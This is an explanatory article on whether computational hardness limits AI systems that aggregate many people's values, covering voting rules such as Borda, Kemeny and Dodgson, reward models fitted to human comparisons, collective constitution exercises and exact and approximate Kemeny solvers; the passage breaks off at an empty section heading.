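# Whether computational limits constrain AI systems that aggregate the values of whole populations

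## How an AI system combines many people's values, and what could limit it

Value aggregation means combining many people's judgments about how an AI system should behave into one result that a developer can build into the system. The result may be a score for every possible reply or a list of written principles. Because people disagree, the method of combining their judgments partly determines whose views prevail. The vocabulary and most of the theorems for studying these methods come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

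One group of those theorems concerns voting methods, including some of the best known, for which no known algorithm works out the result quickly in every case. This might prevent an AI system from following the values of millions of people, depending on which methods developers need and whether some other obstacle limits the system first.

### Profiles, rules and hard counts

The participants are the people whose input counts. They compare alternatives, which may be candidates, principles or replies from a model. The profile is the full collection of the participants' rankings, approvals or comparisons. An aggregation rule, such as a voting rule, is a fixed procedure that turns a profile into a collective outcome.

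Suppose that five people rank three principles worded as in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023): choose the response that is "as truthful as possible", the one that "least invades privacy", or the one that is "most friendly". Three people put truthfulness first, privacy second and friendliness last. The other two put privacy first, friendliness second and truthfulness last. A pairwise matrix records, for each pair, how many participants prefer the row to the column:

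| | Truthfulness | Privacy | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | – | 3 | 3 |
| Privacy | 2 | – | 5 |
| Friendliness | 2 | 0 | – |

The Borda rule scores an alternative by how often participants prefer it to the others, which is the sum of its row. Privacy wins with 7 out of a possible 10, ahead of truthfulness with 6 and friendliness with 2. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the participants' own rankings. The order truthfulness, privacy, friendliness has four, because two people prefer both privacy and friendliness to truthfulness. Swapping truthfulness and privacy raises the count to five, and every other order has more. Truthfulness therefore wins under Kemeny. A majority prefers it to each rival, while privacy has the advantage that nobody ranks it last.

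Three alternatives can be ranked in six ways, and 200 can be ranked in more than 10 to the power of 374. A good algorithm may skip nearly all of these rankings, so their number alone does not prove that a problem is difficult. Showing that a problem is NP-hard is stronger evidence. NP is a class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in time that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size. For example, suppose six people could form three possible teams: Ann, Ben and Cal; Cal, Dee and Eve; Dee, Eve and Fay. The task is to choose teams so that everyone is on exactly one. The first and last teams work, and this is quick to check, but no known method always finds such a choice quickly when the list of teams is long. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so no known algorithm solves every instance of it in polynomial time. *A Richer Understanding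 of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) surveys proofs that finding the Kemeny winner is NP-hard.

### Comparisons that train a reward model

Developers have combined people's judgments in three main ways, none of which requires the Kemeny rule. The standard one is reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores responses, and then trains the AI system to produce responses with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting the reward model is a form of preference aggregation when annotators hold different values.

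They also identify the rule as Borda count under certain conditions. Rewards are usually fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the reward, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. If the developer knows what share of the population prefers each response in every pair, and any response can take any reward, the fitted rewards rank the responses exactly by Borda score.

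At the best fit, no small change to any reward reduces the loss, so the loss has zero derivative with respect to each reward. This requires that, for every response, the average win rate the model predicts against a randomly drawn rival equals the actual average win rate, which is the Borda score. The predicted win rate is the same increasing function of the reward for every response, so a higher reward always goes with a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to Zermelo.

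The five rankings above show the effect if we treat the three alternatives as responses and compare each pair equally often. The fitted model gives rewards of about 1.55 to the privacy response, 1.24 to the truthful one and 0 to the friendly one. It predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer privacy to truthfulness, when only 40 per cent do, and that 82 per cent prefer privacy to friendliness, when everyone does. The two predictions average 70 per cent, which is privacy's Borda score.

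The most common way of putting human judgments into an AI system approximates a rule that needs only addition. Training the model takes a lot of computing, but not because the rule is hard to apply. The approximation can be loose because real annotators compare only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the reward model has to generalise to unseen responses, unseen prompts and people nobody asked.

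Small choices in handling the data also matter. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the split on each pair of responses with the majority's verdict before fitting. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which orders responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, truthfulness wins two contests and privacy wins one, so this apparent data cleaning reverses the result.

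### Votes on written principles

People can also judge the principles themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an exercise that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023 with 1,002 American adults. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. (The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but these totals give 38.) Even if every vote had been on one of the 275 remaining statements, the average participant would have voted on less than a seventh of them.

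To select principles, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that would agree with it by the estimated share of the other. A statement with 90 per cent support in both groups scores 0.81. One with 95 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in the other scores 0.57, regardless of the size of either group. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own list, which put the cut-off at about 0.72. They merged similar statements by hand, so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight, and ended with 75 principles. A model trained on these showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list and did equally well on language and mathematics tests.

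Anthropic's current practice is different. VICE's *Claude's Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's January 2026 constitution replaced its earlier list of standalone principles and that the main author was Amanda Askell, the company's in-house philosopher.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each and explained their choices, rather than voting on principles. OpenAI compared their rankings with those a reasoning model produced by applying the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Where they differed, researchers or a reasoning model proposed changes to the Model Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

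A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), came closer to a vote on principles. It drew on the same study, in which participants had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, with ratings from an average of about 17 people per prompt. To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, 685 of them from the original group, rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. They combined these rankings by averaging each response's position, which again amounts to a Borda count. Scores based on the criteria matched the combined ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs of responses.

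### Statements that a language model drafts

The third way is to have a language model write the collective position. The model reads what participants have said and drafts a text meant to reflect them all, which people or another model may then judge. OpenAI's automated proposals for the Model Spec are one example. Another is a step in *CoVal* in which a language model, with human review, merged overlapping criteria and kept up to four compatible ones per prompt. There is no formula for working out how much each participant's words counted towards such a text.

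The exercises that produced principles or changes to a specification each involved about a thousand people. Two larger surveys gathered opinions without turning them into rules for a model. Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to question Claude users in 159 countries. OpenAI lists the small sample, but not computing time, among the limitations of its own exercise. It also says that having a researcher read the responses and propose changes will not work well with more people.

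### The argument of 1989

Concern about computation predates these systems. In *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) studied a rule that the mathematician and novelist Lewis Carroll had proposed in 1876. If one alternative beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, Carroll's rule elects it. Otherwise, the rule elects the alternative that would need the fewest swaps of adjacent alternatives in people's rankings to beat all the others.

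The rule is needed because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three people rank the principles in these orders: truthfulness, privacy, friendliness; privacy, friendliness, truthfulness; and friendliness, truthfulness, privacy. Truthfulness beats privacy, privacy beats friendliness, and friendliness beats truthfulness, each by two to one. Swapping friendliness and truthfulness in the third ranking would make truthfulness the winner, and a single swap elsewhere would do the same for either rival, so all three tie. In a large election the swaps interact, and scoring a principle requires finding the smallest combination that makes it win. Bartholdi and his co-authors showed that puzzles like the one about teams of three can be rewritten as questions about such elections, so a fast method for computing Carroll's scores would also solve those puzzles quickly.

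They concluded that the rule can be impractical. Faliszewski and colleagues explain that a rule is of little practical use if working out who won is intractable, however attractive its mathematical properties. In Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice*, Bartholdi says that a candidate's term might expire before anyone could determine that the candidate had won.

The 1989 paper went further and proposed "impracticality theorems", according to which any fair voting scheme must sometimes require excessive computation. The Borda rule needs only addition, so it cannot count as fair in this sense. One objection to it is that, in the five-person example, it passed over truthfulness, which a majority preferred to each rival. A developer who accepts Borda avoids the computational problem, but one who insists on electing such majority favourites while keeping other attractive properties may have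 to accept a rule that is hard to compute. The theorems concern the worst case, which real preference profiles may seldom resemble.

### Ten million people and 200 principles

Suppose ten million people, far more than in any of these exercises, judge 200 proposed principles for how an AI system should behave. The developer wants a collective ranking that shows which principles to adopt and which should prevail when two conflict. That makes 19,900 pairs of principles to compare. Four obstacles could keep the developer from producing this ranking.

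Computation is the obstacle if the developer has a complete and honest profile but still cannot find the outcome in useful time. The 1989 argument addresses only this obstacle. Whether it arises depends on the voting rule. Borda requires 200 row totals, while Kemeny requires a search among rankings. The vote also involves many people and many principles, and the difficulty may come from only one of these.

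The profile may never be complete, so missing information is a separate limit. At ten seconds per comparison, one person would need 55 hours to judge every pair. If their views were perfectly consistent, a sorting procedure could skip most pairs, but they would still have to answer about 1,250 questions, which would take three and a half hours. Participants in the 2023 exercise cast fewer than 40 votes each.

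Strategic behaviour is another problem, and a faster computer would not help with it. Suppose two of the three people who favour truthfulness in the five-person example falsely rank privacy last. Privacy drops to 5 points while truthfulness keeps its 6, so the two get the result they wanted. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat AI training as open to the same problem and look for strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. One such rule is to follow a single participant drawn at random, which suggests how much a developer might have to give up for the guarantee.

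The need for public checking is a limit when the developer can compute an outcome but outsiders cannot confirm that it follows from what people said. Anyone with the pairwise matrix could redo a Borda count of 200 principles in a spreadsheet, but they could not check a reward model or a machine-drafted text this way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of aggregation rules that developers train from data, lists certifying and auditing such rules among the field's unsolved problems. OpenAI concedes that people may find the many automated parts of its own process too hard to interpret for the result to have enough legitimacy.

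## Whether the number of people or the number of options makes the computation hard

When ten million people rank 200 principles under the Kemeny rule, the number of principles makes the computation hard. The rule first counts people's preferences and then searches for the best ranking. An additional person makes the count slightly longer, while an additional principle can more than double the search time.

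### Counting the people

To build the pairwise matrix, a program reads the rankings one at a time. For each pair of principles, it adds one to the count for whichever principle that person ranks higher. With 19,900 pairs, ten million complete rankings require about 2 × 10^11 additions, which a processor doing a billion a second would finish in under four minutes. The developer can also split the work across machines, because the order of addition does not matter. A hundred machines could each process 100,000 rankings and then add their tables together.

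The table has as many cells as a table for ten people. Each count can reach ten million and so takes 24 binary digits instead of four, but with one count per pair of options, the whole table fits in about 60 kilobytes. Once the table is finished, the program can discard the rankings.

It can do so because the Kemeny rule uses nothing else. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, shows this by looking at one pair at a time. Suppose *a* people prefer truthfulness to privacy and a smaller number, *b*, prefer privacy. A collective ranking that puts truthfulness higher disagrees with *b* people. One that puts privacy higher disagrees with *a* people, which is *b* plus the majority's margin, *a* − *b*. Over all pairs:

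total disagreements = sum of the smaller counts + sum of the margins of the majorities that the ranking contradicts

The sum of the smaller counts is the same for every ranking, so the Kemeny ranking is the one for which the contradicted majorities have the smallest total margin. In the earlier example with five people, the smaller counts are 2, 2 and 0. The Kemeny ranking contradicts no majority there, so its four disagreements all come from these counts.

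If the majorities contain no cycle, some ranking contradicts none of them, and a program can find it quickly by sorting. If there are cycles, the ranking has to contradict at least one majority in each, while keeping the total margin of the contradicted majorities as low as possible. Computer scientists call this the feedback arc set problem. They draw each majority as an arrow between two options and look for the set of arrows with the smallest total margin that can be reversed so that no route along the arrows returns to its starting point.

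Once a population passes a modest size, adding people does not make the possible patterns of majority preference more complicated. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1959 result by Stearns which implies that 202 people are enough to produce any pattern of majorities and ties among 200 alternatives. Millions more people can change the margins, but they cannot create any cycles that 202 people could not.

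### Searching the rankings

The simplest search tries all 200! orders of the principles. A dynamic programme, which solves small parts of the problem first and reuses the results, is much faster. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (Bredereck, 2010) describes and tests one that Betzler and colleagues had developed.

For every subset of the principles, the programme finds the lowest number of disagreements with which it can rank that subset alone. It tries each member in first place and looks up the best result for the rest:

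C(S) = the minimum, over each *c* in S, of [ C(S without *c*) + the sum of N(*d*, *c*) over every other *d* in S ]

Here C(S) is the smallest possible number of disagreements when ranking the subset S, and N(*d*, *c*) is the number of people who prefer *d* to *c*. In the five-person example, putting truthfulness first creates 4 disagreements, because two people prefer privacy to it and two prefer friendliness. Ranking privacy above friendliness adds none, so the total is 4. Starting with privacy gives a total of 5, and starting with friendliness gives 10. The method works because the number of disagreements created by putting truthfulness above the other two does not depend on how those two are ordered.

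A set of *m* principles has 2^m subsets, and processing each subset takes at most about m² additions. The last column below assumes a billion steps per second.

| Principles | Possible orders | Steps, 2^m × m² | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 4.2 × 10^8 | under half a second |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 9.7 × 10^11 | 16 minutes |
| 40 | 8.2 × 10^47 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 20 days |
| 200 | 7.9 × 10^374 | 6.4 × 10^64 | 2 × 10^48 years |

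The programme also stores a result for every subset, about a billion results for 30 principles. Bredereck could compute exact rankings for real data with up to 30 alternatives, and he found that the number of votes made no noticeable difference to the running time. In one test he treated each Formula One race as a vote on the drivers and obtained the Kemeny ranking for almost every season from 1961 to 2008 within a few hours.

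The number of people matters little even when the Kemeny rule is extended from pairs to larger sets of alternatives. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) introduces such an extension and solves it with a similar programme in about 2^m × m² × *n* steps for *m* principles and *n* people. Doubling the population doubles the time, and adding a single principle has roughly the same effect.

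The last row of the table shows that this programme cannot handle 200 principles, but other methods might, because solvers and approximations can avoid much of the search.

### Hardness with a handful of rankings

If the computation uses people's preferences only by adding them up, having fewer people should not make the search easy. Researchers needed decades to prove this. The 1989 proof that the Kemeny rule is NP-hard relied on profiles in which the number of people grew with the number of alternatives, so it left open whether the problem was easy for a panel of three or four.

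With one person, the Kemeny ranking is that person's ranking. With two people, either person's ranking is optimal, because any order disagrees with exactly one of them on each pair they dispute. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard for four people and for every larger even number. They were interested in combining search engine results, where a few "voters" rank a great many web pages.

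Bachmeier and colleagues give a short proof that the computation is hard even with four people. The proof starts with any feedback arc set problem and puts a new alternative halfway along each arrow, so that an arrow from A to B becomes one from A to the new alternative and one from there to B. Every cycle survives, and reversing either half of an old arrow breaks the same cycles as reversing the whole arrow, so the smallest number of reversals needed stays the same. Two rankings can produce all the arrows that lead to the new alternatives, and two more can produce all the arrows that lead away from them. The four people tie on every other pair. A fast method for combining four people's rankings would therefore solve every feedback arc set problem quickly.

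This construction depends on ties, which cannot occur when an odd number of people rank every alternative. With an odd number, there is an arrow between every two alternatives, and nobody had shown that this version of the feedback arc set problem was hard until the mid-2000s. Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven people could produce a slight variant of the pattern of majorities in one of the proofs, by Conitzer, so the computation is hard even with seven people. It is also hard with any larger odd number, because adding two people with exactly opposite rankings does not change the majority on any pair. Bachmeier and colleagues also examined hardness proofs for several other rules based on majorities and found that none needed more than 11 people.

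That left the cases of three and five people. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) settled both in July 2026 with a proof that an AI model had found. Peters gave the papers by Bachmeier and Conitzer to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model in a mode that encourages it to use many subagents, and warned it not to reuse Conitzer's construction. After about six hours and 45 minutes, it produced a complicated proof for five people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then made little progress on the case of three, but left notes and scripts. Using these and the proof for five, the OpenAI model found a proof for three in roughly four hours. Peters simplified the argument with help from both companies' models and wrote the paper himself. He and Claude models also formalised the proof that the reduction is correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so readers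 don't have to trust the model that found it.

The proof starts from an older NP-hard problem called maximum cut. Given a network of points and links, the task is to divide the points into a left group and a right group so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Peters turns such a network into three people's rankings:

- Each point becomes six large blocks of alternatives, whose majorities form overlapping cycles. Exactly two orders of the six blocks contradict the fewest majorities. One of these orders means that the point is on the left, and the other means that it is on the right. The blocks are so large that no saving elsewhere could make up for using a different order.
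- Each link becomes two more alternatives. One has a cheap position in the ranking if at least one end of the link is on the left, and the other does if at least one end is on the right. Both get cheap positions only when the link runs between the groups.

The Kemeny ranking gives a division that cuts as many links as possible, so a fast way to compute the ranking would also be a fast way to solve maximum cut. Three people are enough to make the computation hard because Peters designed the pattern of majorities so that three rankings produce each one by two to one.

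The profiles in this proof are far larger than a vote on 200 principles. For a network of *v* points, each block contains 1,000 × (v + 1)^4 alternatives, so a network of only ten points requires more than 800 million alternatives. A developer therefore cannot use the proof to predict whether the computation will be hard for a particular profile of 200 principles.

Madarasi independently proved the same result, also starting from maximum cut. He also showed that, unless P equals NP, there is no fast general way to tell whether a proposed ranking is optimal, even with three people. P equals NP would mean that every problem in NP has a fast solution. Someone who finds a better ranking can easily show that the proposed one is not optimal, but it is hard to show that no better ranking exists.

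### How large the majorities are

Madarasi's paper also identifies how much agreement guarantees that the Kemeny ranking is easy to compute. If more than two-thirds of the people prefer the same option in each pair, the majority preferences have no cycles and form a single order. That order is the only Kemeny ranking, and finding it takes little more computation than building the pairwise matrix.

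To see why, suppose that truthfulness beat privacy, privacy beat friendliness and friendliness beat truthfulness, each with the support of more than two-thirds of the people. Fewer than a third would disagree with each result, so the dissenters together could not include everyone. At least one person would therefore agree with all three results, which no single ranking allows. Longer cycles are impossible too, because when every pair of options has a majority winner, any longer cycle implies a cycle of three.

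The guarantee no longer holds when majorities are exactly two-thirds. For any fixed number of three or more people, the problem is NP-hard if pairs may have majorities of two-thirds or less. Peters's profiles are exactly at this threshold, since every pair splits two to one. With four people, the problem is easy if every pair splits at least three to one but hard if some pairs can tie.

In the running example, the guarantee holds only if at least 6,666,667 people prefer the same option in each of the 19,900 pairs, so one closely contested pair is enough to lose it. A profile can still be easy to compute without the guarantee. In the five-person example, truthfulness beats privacy with only 60 per cent, but the majorities form no cycle, so the Kemeny ranking follows them.

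### When more people make the count easier

Dodgson's rule, named after Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), scores each alternative by the number of swaps it needs to beat every rival. Homan and Hemaspaandra (2005), in *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners*, note that deciding whether an alternative wins is equally hard in the worst case under Dodgson and Kemeny. Dodgson's rule has a polynomial-time method if either the number of people or the number of alternatives stays below a fixed limit, whereas limiting the number of people to three does not make the problem easier for Kemeny.

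Five principles can be ranked in only 120 ways, so a program can replace the population with a count of how many people hold each ranking, then work out how many rankings of each kind to change. With few people, it can try every way of moving one principle up their rankings. With three people and 200 principles, there are at most eight million combinations to try for each principle, but with ten people there are up to about 10^23.

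Adding people makes an exact search for Dodgson scores much slower. In *Efficient Dodgson-Score Calculation Using Heuristics and Parallel Computing* (Recknagel and Besold, 2015), the simplest program reliably handled 22 alternatives with three voters but only five alternatives with nine voters. Recknagel and Besold also cite a proof that computing the score is W[1]-hard in the number of voters. This is strong evidence that, in the worst case, the exponent in the running time has to grow with the number of people.

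In a very large vote, though, a program can usually avoid this search. For each principle and each rival, Homan and Hemaspaandra's greedy method counts how many votes the rival leads by and how many people rank the rival directly above the principle. Suppose privacy leads truthfulness by 17 votes to 3, so truthfulness needs eight people to switch to beat privacy. If at least eight people rank privacy directly above truthfulness, swapping the two in eight of those rankings is enough. Fewer swaps cannot work, because each swap of neighbours affects only one contest and changes the lead by two votes.

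The method repeats this for every rival. Each person can supply a swap against only one rival, since only one rival can be directly above truthfulness in any ranking. If there are enough of these swaps for truthfulness to beat every rival it is not already beating, the program adds up the swaps needed and labels the score "definitely". Otherwise it labels the score "maybe". A "definitely" score is always correct. Both tallies are sums over people, so separate machines can compute them, as they can the pairwise matrix.

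More people help because the supply of useful swaps grows faster than the need for them. If everyone ranks the principles at random, one principle typically leads another by about the square root of the number of people. With ten million people, that is around 3,200 votes, which about 1,600 swaps would overturn. Any given rival stands directly above truthfulness in about one ranking in 200, or 50,000 rankings. Homan and Hemaspaandra prove that the chance of getting even one "maybe" is less than

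2(m² − m) × e^(−n/(8m²))

The bound on the method's chance of failure is useful only when the number of people is many times the square of the number of principles. For 200 principles and ten million people, the bound is about two in a billion. With one million people it is above one, so it guarantees nothing, although the method may still succeed.

The proof assumes that people's rankings are independent and that every possible order is equally likely, but real opinions don't fit these assumptions. If 60 per cent of ten million people prefer privacy to truthfulness, privacy leads by two million votes, and truthfulness needs just over a million swaps. If only 50,000 people rank privacy directly above truthfulness, the method returns "maybe". Lopsided opinion can also make the computation easier, because it may produce a principle that beats every other, which the pairwise matrix immediately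 identifies as the Dodgson winner. It is uncertain how well the method works when a population has strong shared opinions but no such favourite. Homan and Hemaspaandra leave open how their method performs when people's votes depend on one another.

### Rules that need the ballots throughout

For some rules, the search still has to use each person's votes. Proportional committee rules choose a set of alternatives that represents groups of people roughly in proportion to their size. A developer might use one to choose 75 of the 200 principles without letting the largest group pick them all. Under proportional approval voting, each person approves any number of principles. Someone who approves *j* of the principles in a set adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*j* points to its score, and the set with the highest score wins. Each additional principle a person approves in the set adds fewer points, which favours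 people who have few of their principles in it.

The pairwise matrix does not contain enough information to calculate this score. Suppose that in one group, one person approves only truthfulness, one only privacy, one only friendliness, and a fourth approves all three. In another group, three people each approve a different pair of these principles and a fourth approves none. In both groups, for any two principles, exactly one person approves the first but not the second, so the matrices are identical. But choosing all three scores about 4.83 points in the first group and 4.5 in the second.

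The number of people can determine whether a program has to search at all. The approval version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule chooses the set of principles that gives the most people at least one they approve. If the set has 75 places and there are only ten people, a program can include one approved principle for each person. With ten million people, 75 places may not be enough to satisfy everyone, and the program then has to search for the set that satisfies the most people.

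A straightforward search under either rule checks every set it tries against up to ten million ballots, whereas a Kemeny search reuses the same 19,900 counts. Each person adds even more computation if a language model has to predict their judgement of each option. Merging identical ballots can reduce the work, but 200 principles allow 2^200 different sets of approvals, so many ballots may be unique.

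## Computing a hard rule exactly, approximately or not at all

A developer can often find the exact Kemeny ranking of 200 or more options within seconds on a laptop, although no known method is fast for every set of input rankings. If the exact search takes too long, the developer can accept a ranking close to the best one or switch to a rule that is easier to compute, but either choice can change which principle comes first.

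Suppose 100 people rank truthfulness, privacy and friendliness. The last column gives the number of pairwise disagreements if the developer adopts each ranking for everyone.

| Ranking | People who hold it | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, privacy, friendliness | 26 | 139 |
| Friendliness, truthfulness, privacy | 26 | 141 |
| Privacy, friendliness, truthfulness | 25 | 143 |
| Truthfulness, friendliness, privacy | 8 | 157 |
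| Privacy, truthfulness, friendliness | 8 | 159 |
| Friendliness, privacy, truthfulness | 7 | 161 |

Truthfulness beats privacy by 60 to 40, privacy beats friendliness by 59 to 41, and friendliness beats truthfulness by 58 to 42. The majorities form a cycle, and the Kemeny ranking, in the first row, contradicts the smallest of them.

### The exact search

An integer programme describes a problem by whole-number unknowns, linear conditions on them and a linear cost to minimise. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, start from the standard one for the Kemeny rule. The unknown c(x, y) is 1 if the collective ranking puts x above y and 0 if it does not. With N(x, y) as the number of people who prefer x to y, the task is to minimise

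the sum over all pairs of [ c(x, y) × N(y, x) + c(y, x) × N(x, y) ]

subject to

- c(x, y) + c(y, x) = 1 for every pair
- c(x, y) + c(y, z) + c(z, x) ≥ 1 for every three different options, in either direction

The last condition prevents cycles by ruling out the case where all three terms are 0, which would mean that y is above x, z is above y and x is above z. For 200 principles, the programme has 19,900 yes-or-no choices and about 2.6 million of these conditions.

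A solver first lets the unknowns take fractional values. This gives a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. Its minimum cannot exceed the best ranking's total disagreement with the voters. If the solution contains only whole numbers, it is a Kemeny ranking. Otherwise the solver picks a pair of options with a fractional value, tries both orders, and drops any branch that cannot improve on the best ranking found so far. The number of branches can grow very quickly. Phung and Hamel report that an ordinary commercial solver becomes slow and unpredictable from about 100 options.

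### Settling pairs before the search

A solver can avoid much of the search when the principles fall into two groups and every principle in the first beats every principle in the second. Every Kemeny ranking then places the whole first group above the second. In any other ranking, some member of the second group would be directly above a member of the first, and swapping the two would reduce the number of disagreements. The solver can therefore rank each group separately.

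Strong majorities can also determine where a single principle ranks. In *Space reduction techniques for the 3-wise Kemeny problem*, Phung and Hamel (2023) cite a result by Betzler and colleagues that if every comparison between a principle and a rival has a majority of at least three-quarters, the principle ranks above every rival it beats and below every rival that beats it.

Their later paper tests one pair at a time, a method that can be illustrated with the 100 rankings. A majority of 59 to 41 puts privacy above friendliness, and a Kemeny ranking must do the same. If friendliness were directly above privacy, swapping them would remove 18 disagreements. If truthfulness stood between them, moving friendliness to the bottom would remove 18 disagreements and add 16. Either change would improve the ranking, so it could not have been the best. The same reasoning puts truthfulness above privacy,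 which settles the whole ranking without a search.

With 200 principles, any selection of the others might stand between two of them, and there are too many selections to check. The test therefore covers them all at once. It places x above y if

margin of x over y > the minimum, over α from 0 to 1, of the sum over z of max(0, α × margin of y over z + (1 − α) × margin of z over x)

A negative margin means a defeat, and z ranges over every principle that could still be ranked between y and x. In any ranking with y above x, the developer could move y to just below x or move x to just above y. The number α weights these two moves. If the condition holds, their weighted average is an improvement whichever principles are ranked between y and x, so at least one of the moves is an improvement.

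An older version of the test, by Milosz and Hamel, weights the repairs equally. For privacy and friendliness, the second repair would move privacy to the top, removing 18 disagreements and adding 20. The average gain is zero, so the older test doesn't settle the pair's order. The new test does, because it can put all the weight on the first repair. Each settled pair leaves fewer principles that could stand between the two in another pair, so the program repeats the test until it settles no new pairs. Like the Kemeny search, it needs only the pairwise matrix.

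### How long the exact search takes

Phung and Hamel ran their method on a MacBook Air with Gurobi, a commercial solver. They took their real profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. More than 5,300 of these had at least 20 options and some cycle to resolve. One group of 600 profiles, with 161 to 700 options each, took an average of half a second each. The same profiles took 27 seconds when the solver had to rely on the division into groups and its own shortcuts.

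The profiles with the least agreement took longer. Those with 200 to 320 options took 1.5 seconds on average, and those with 321 to 1,080 options took 3.5 seconds. The method failed on only four profiles in the whole library, with the solver limited to five minutes for each. All four contained a block of more than 200 options that majorities alone could not divide.

Phung and Hamel also generated 2,400 random profiles of 100 options by scattering people's rankings around a reference ranking. Again only four remained unsolved. All four had five people and almost no agreement, because each person had a 50.5 per cent chance of putting two options that were adjacent in the reference ranking in the same order.

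For 500 options and ten people, they timed only the preparation. When the chance of ordering neighbours correctly was 54 per cent, settling pairs reduced the largest block from 206 options to 30 on average. At 51 per cent, the program settled 95 per cent of all pairs, but the largest block still contained about 496 of the 500 options, because a few unsettled pairs can hold a large block together.

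The real profiles came from small groups, averaging between 13 and 45 people in each size range. With more people, the random profiles would be easier to solve. If each of ten million people had a 50.5 per cent chance of correctly ordering two neighbouring options in the reference ranking, the expected margin would be about 100,000 votes, with random variation of only about 3,000. The majorities would almost certainly follow the reference ranking, so no search would be needed.

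Real populations contain groups with different priorities, so majority preferences can form cycles however large the population is. If 100,000 people held each of the 100 rankings above, the cycle would remain. The time needed to rank the 200 principles exactly would therefore depend on how many of them are linked by such cycles.

### Rankings that are close to the best

If the search does not finish, the developer can use a fast method with a guaranteed limit on its error. One of the simplest uses Spearman's footrule, which measures the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each principle moves. To find the ranking with the smallest total distance from everyone's rankings, a program calculates how much distance each principle would add in each position. It then solves an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, for which fast methods exist.

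This ranking has at most twice as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) explains this bound in its survey of such methods. The footrule distance between two rankings is at least their number of pairwise disagreements and at most twice that number. The footrule ranking therefore has no more disagreements than its footrule total. Because the footrule ranking has the smallest possible footrule total, that total is at most the Kemeny ranking's footrule total, which is at most twice the Kemeny ranking's disagreements.

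The Copeland rule, which ranks options by their number of majority wins, produces a ranking whose Kemeny score is at most four times the minimum. This guarantee is weaker, but the rule always puts first an option that beats every other. The other established methods in the survey, including the footrule, can fail to do this, so a developer who chose Kemeny to respect such majorities could lose that property by using one of them as an approximation.

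Much tighter guarantees are possible in theory. In 2007, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy gave a polynomial-time approximation scheme for the Kemeny rule. For any permitted error the developer chooses, such as 1 per cent, the running time is polynomial in the number of options, but it can rise steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

Even a small error can change the winner. In the example with 100 people, the ranking "friendliness, truthfulness, privacy" has 141 disagreements, only 1.4 per cent more than the minimum, but it puts friendliness first instead of truthfulness. The ranking "truthfulness, friendliness, privacy" has 13 per cent more disagreements than the minimum but has the right winner. Under the footrule, this ranking ties with the best one, at a total distance of 264.

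The problem grows with the number of principles. Suppose the best ranking of 200 principles contradicts 40 per cent of ten million people's pairwise judgements, or about 80 billion. An algorithm guaranteed to come within 0.1 per cent of that minimum could return a ranking that contradicts 80 million more. That is enough to move the principle in 50th place to the top, even if the 49 above it beat it by an average of 58 per cent to 42. This error does no harm if the developer only wants a list of the best 75 principles, but it matters if the ranking decides which principle prevails when two conflict.

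Approximate methods often find an exact optimum. Phung and Hamel tested one that splits large blocks into pieces of at most 16 options and solves each piece exactly. With 50 options, it found a Kemeny ranking for all 100 random profiles when there were 20 people, but for only 26 when there were five.

### Dodgson's and Young's scores

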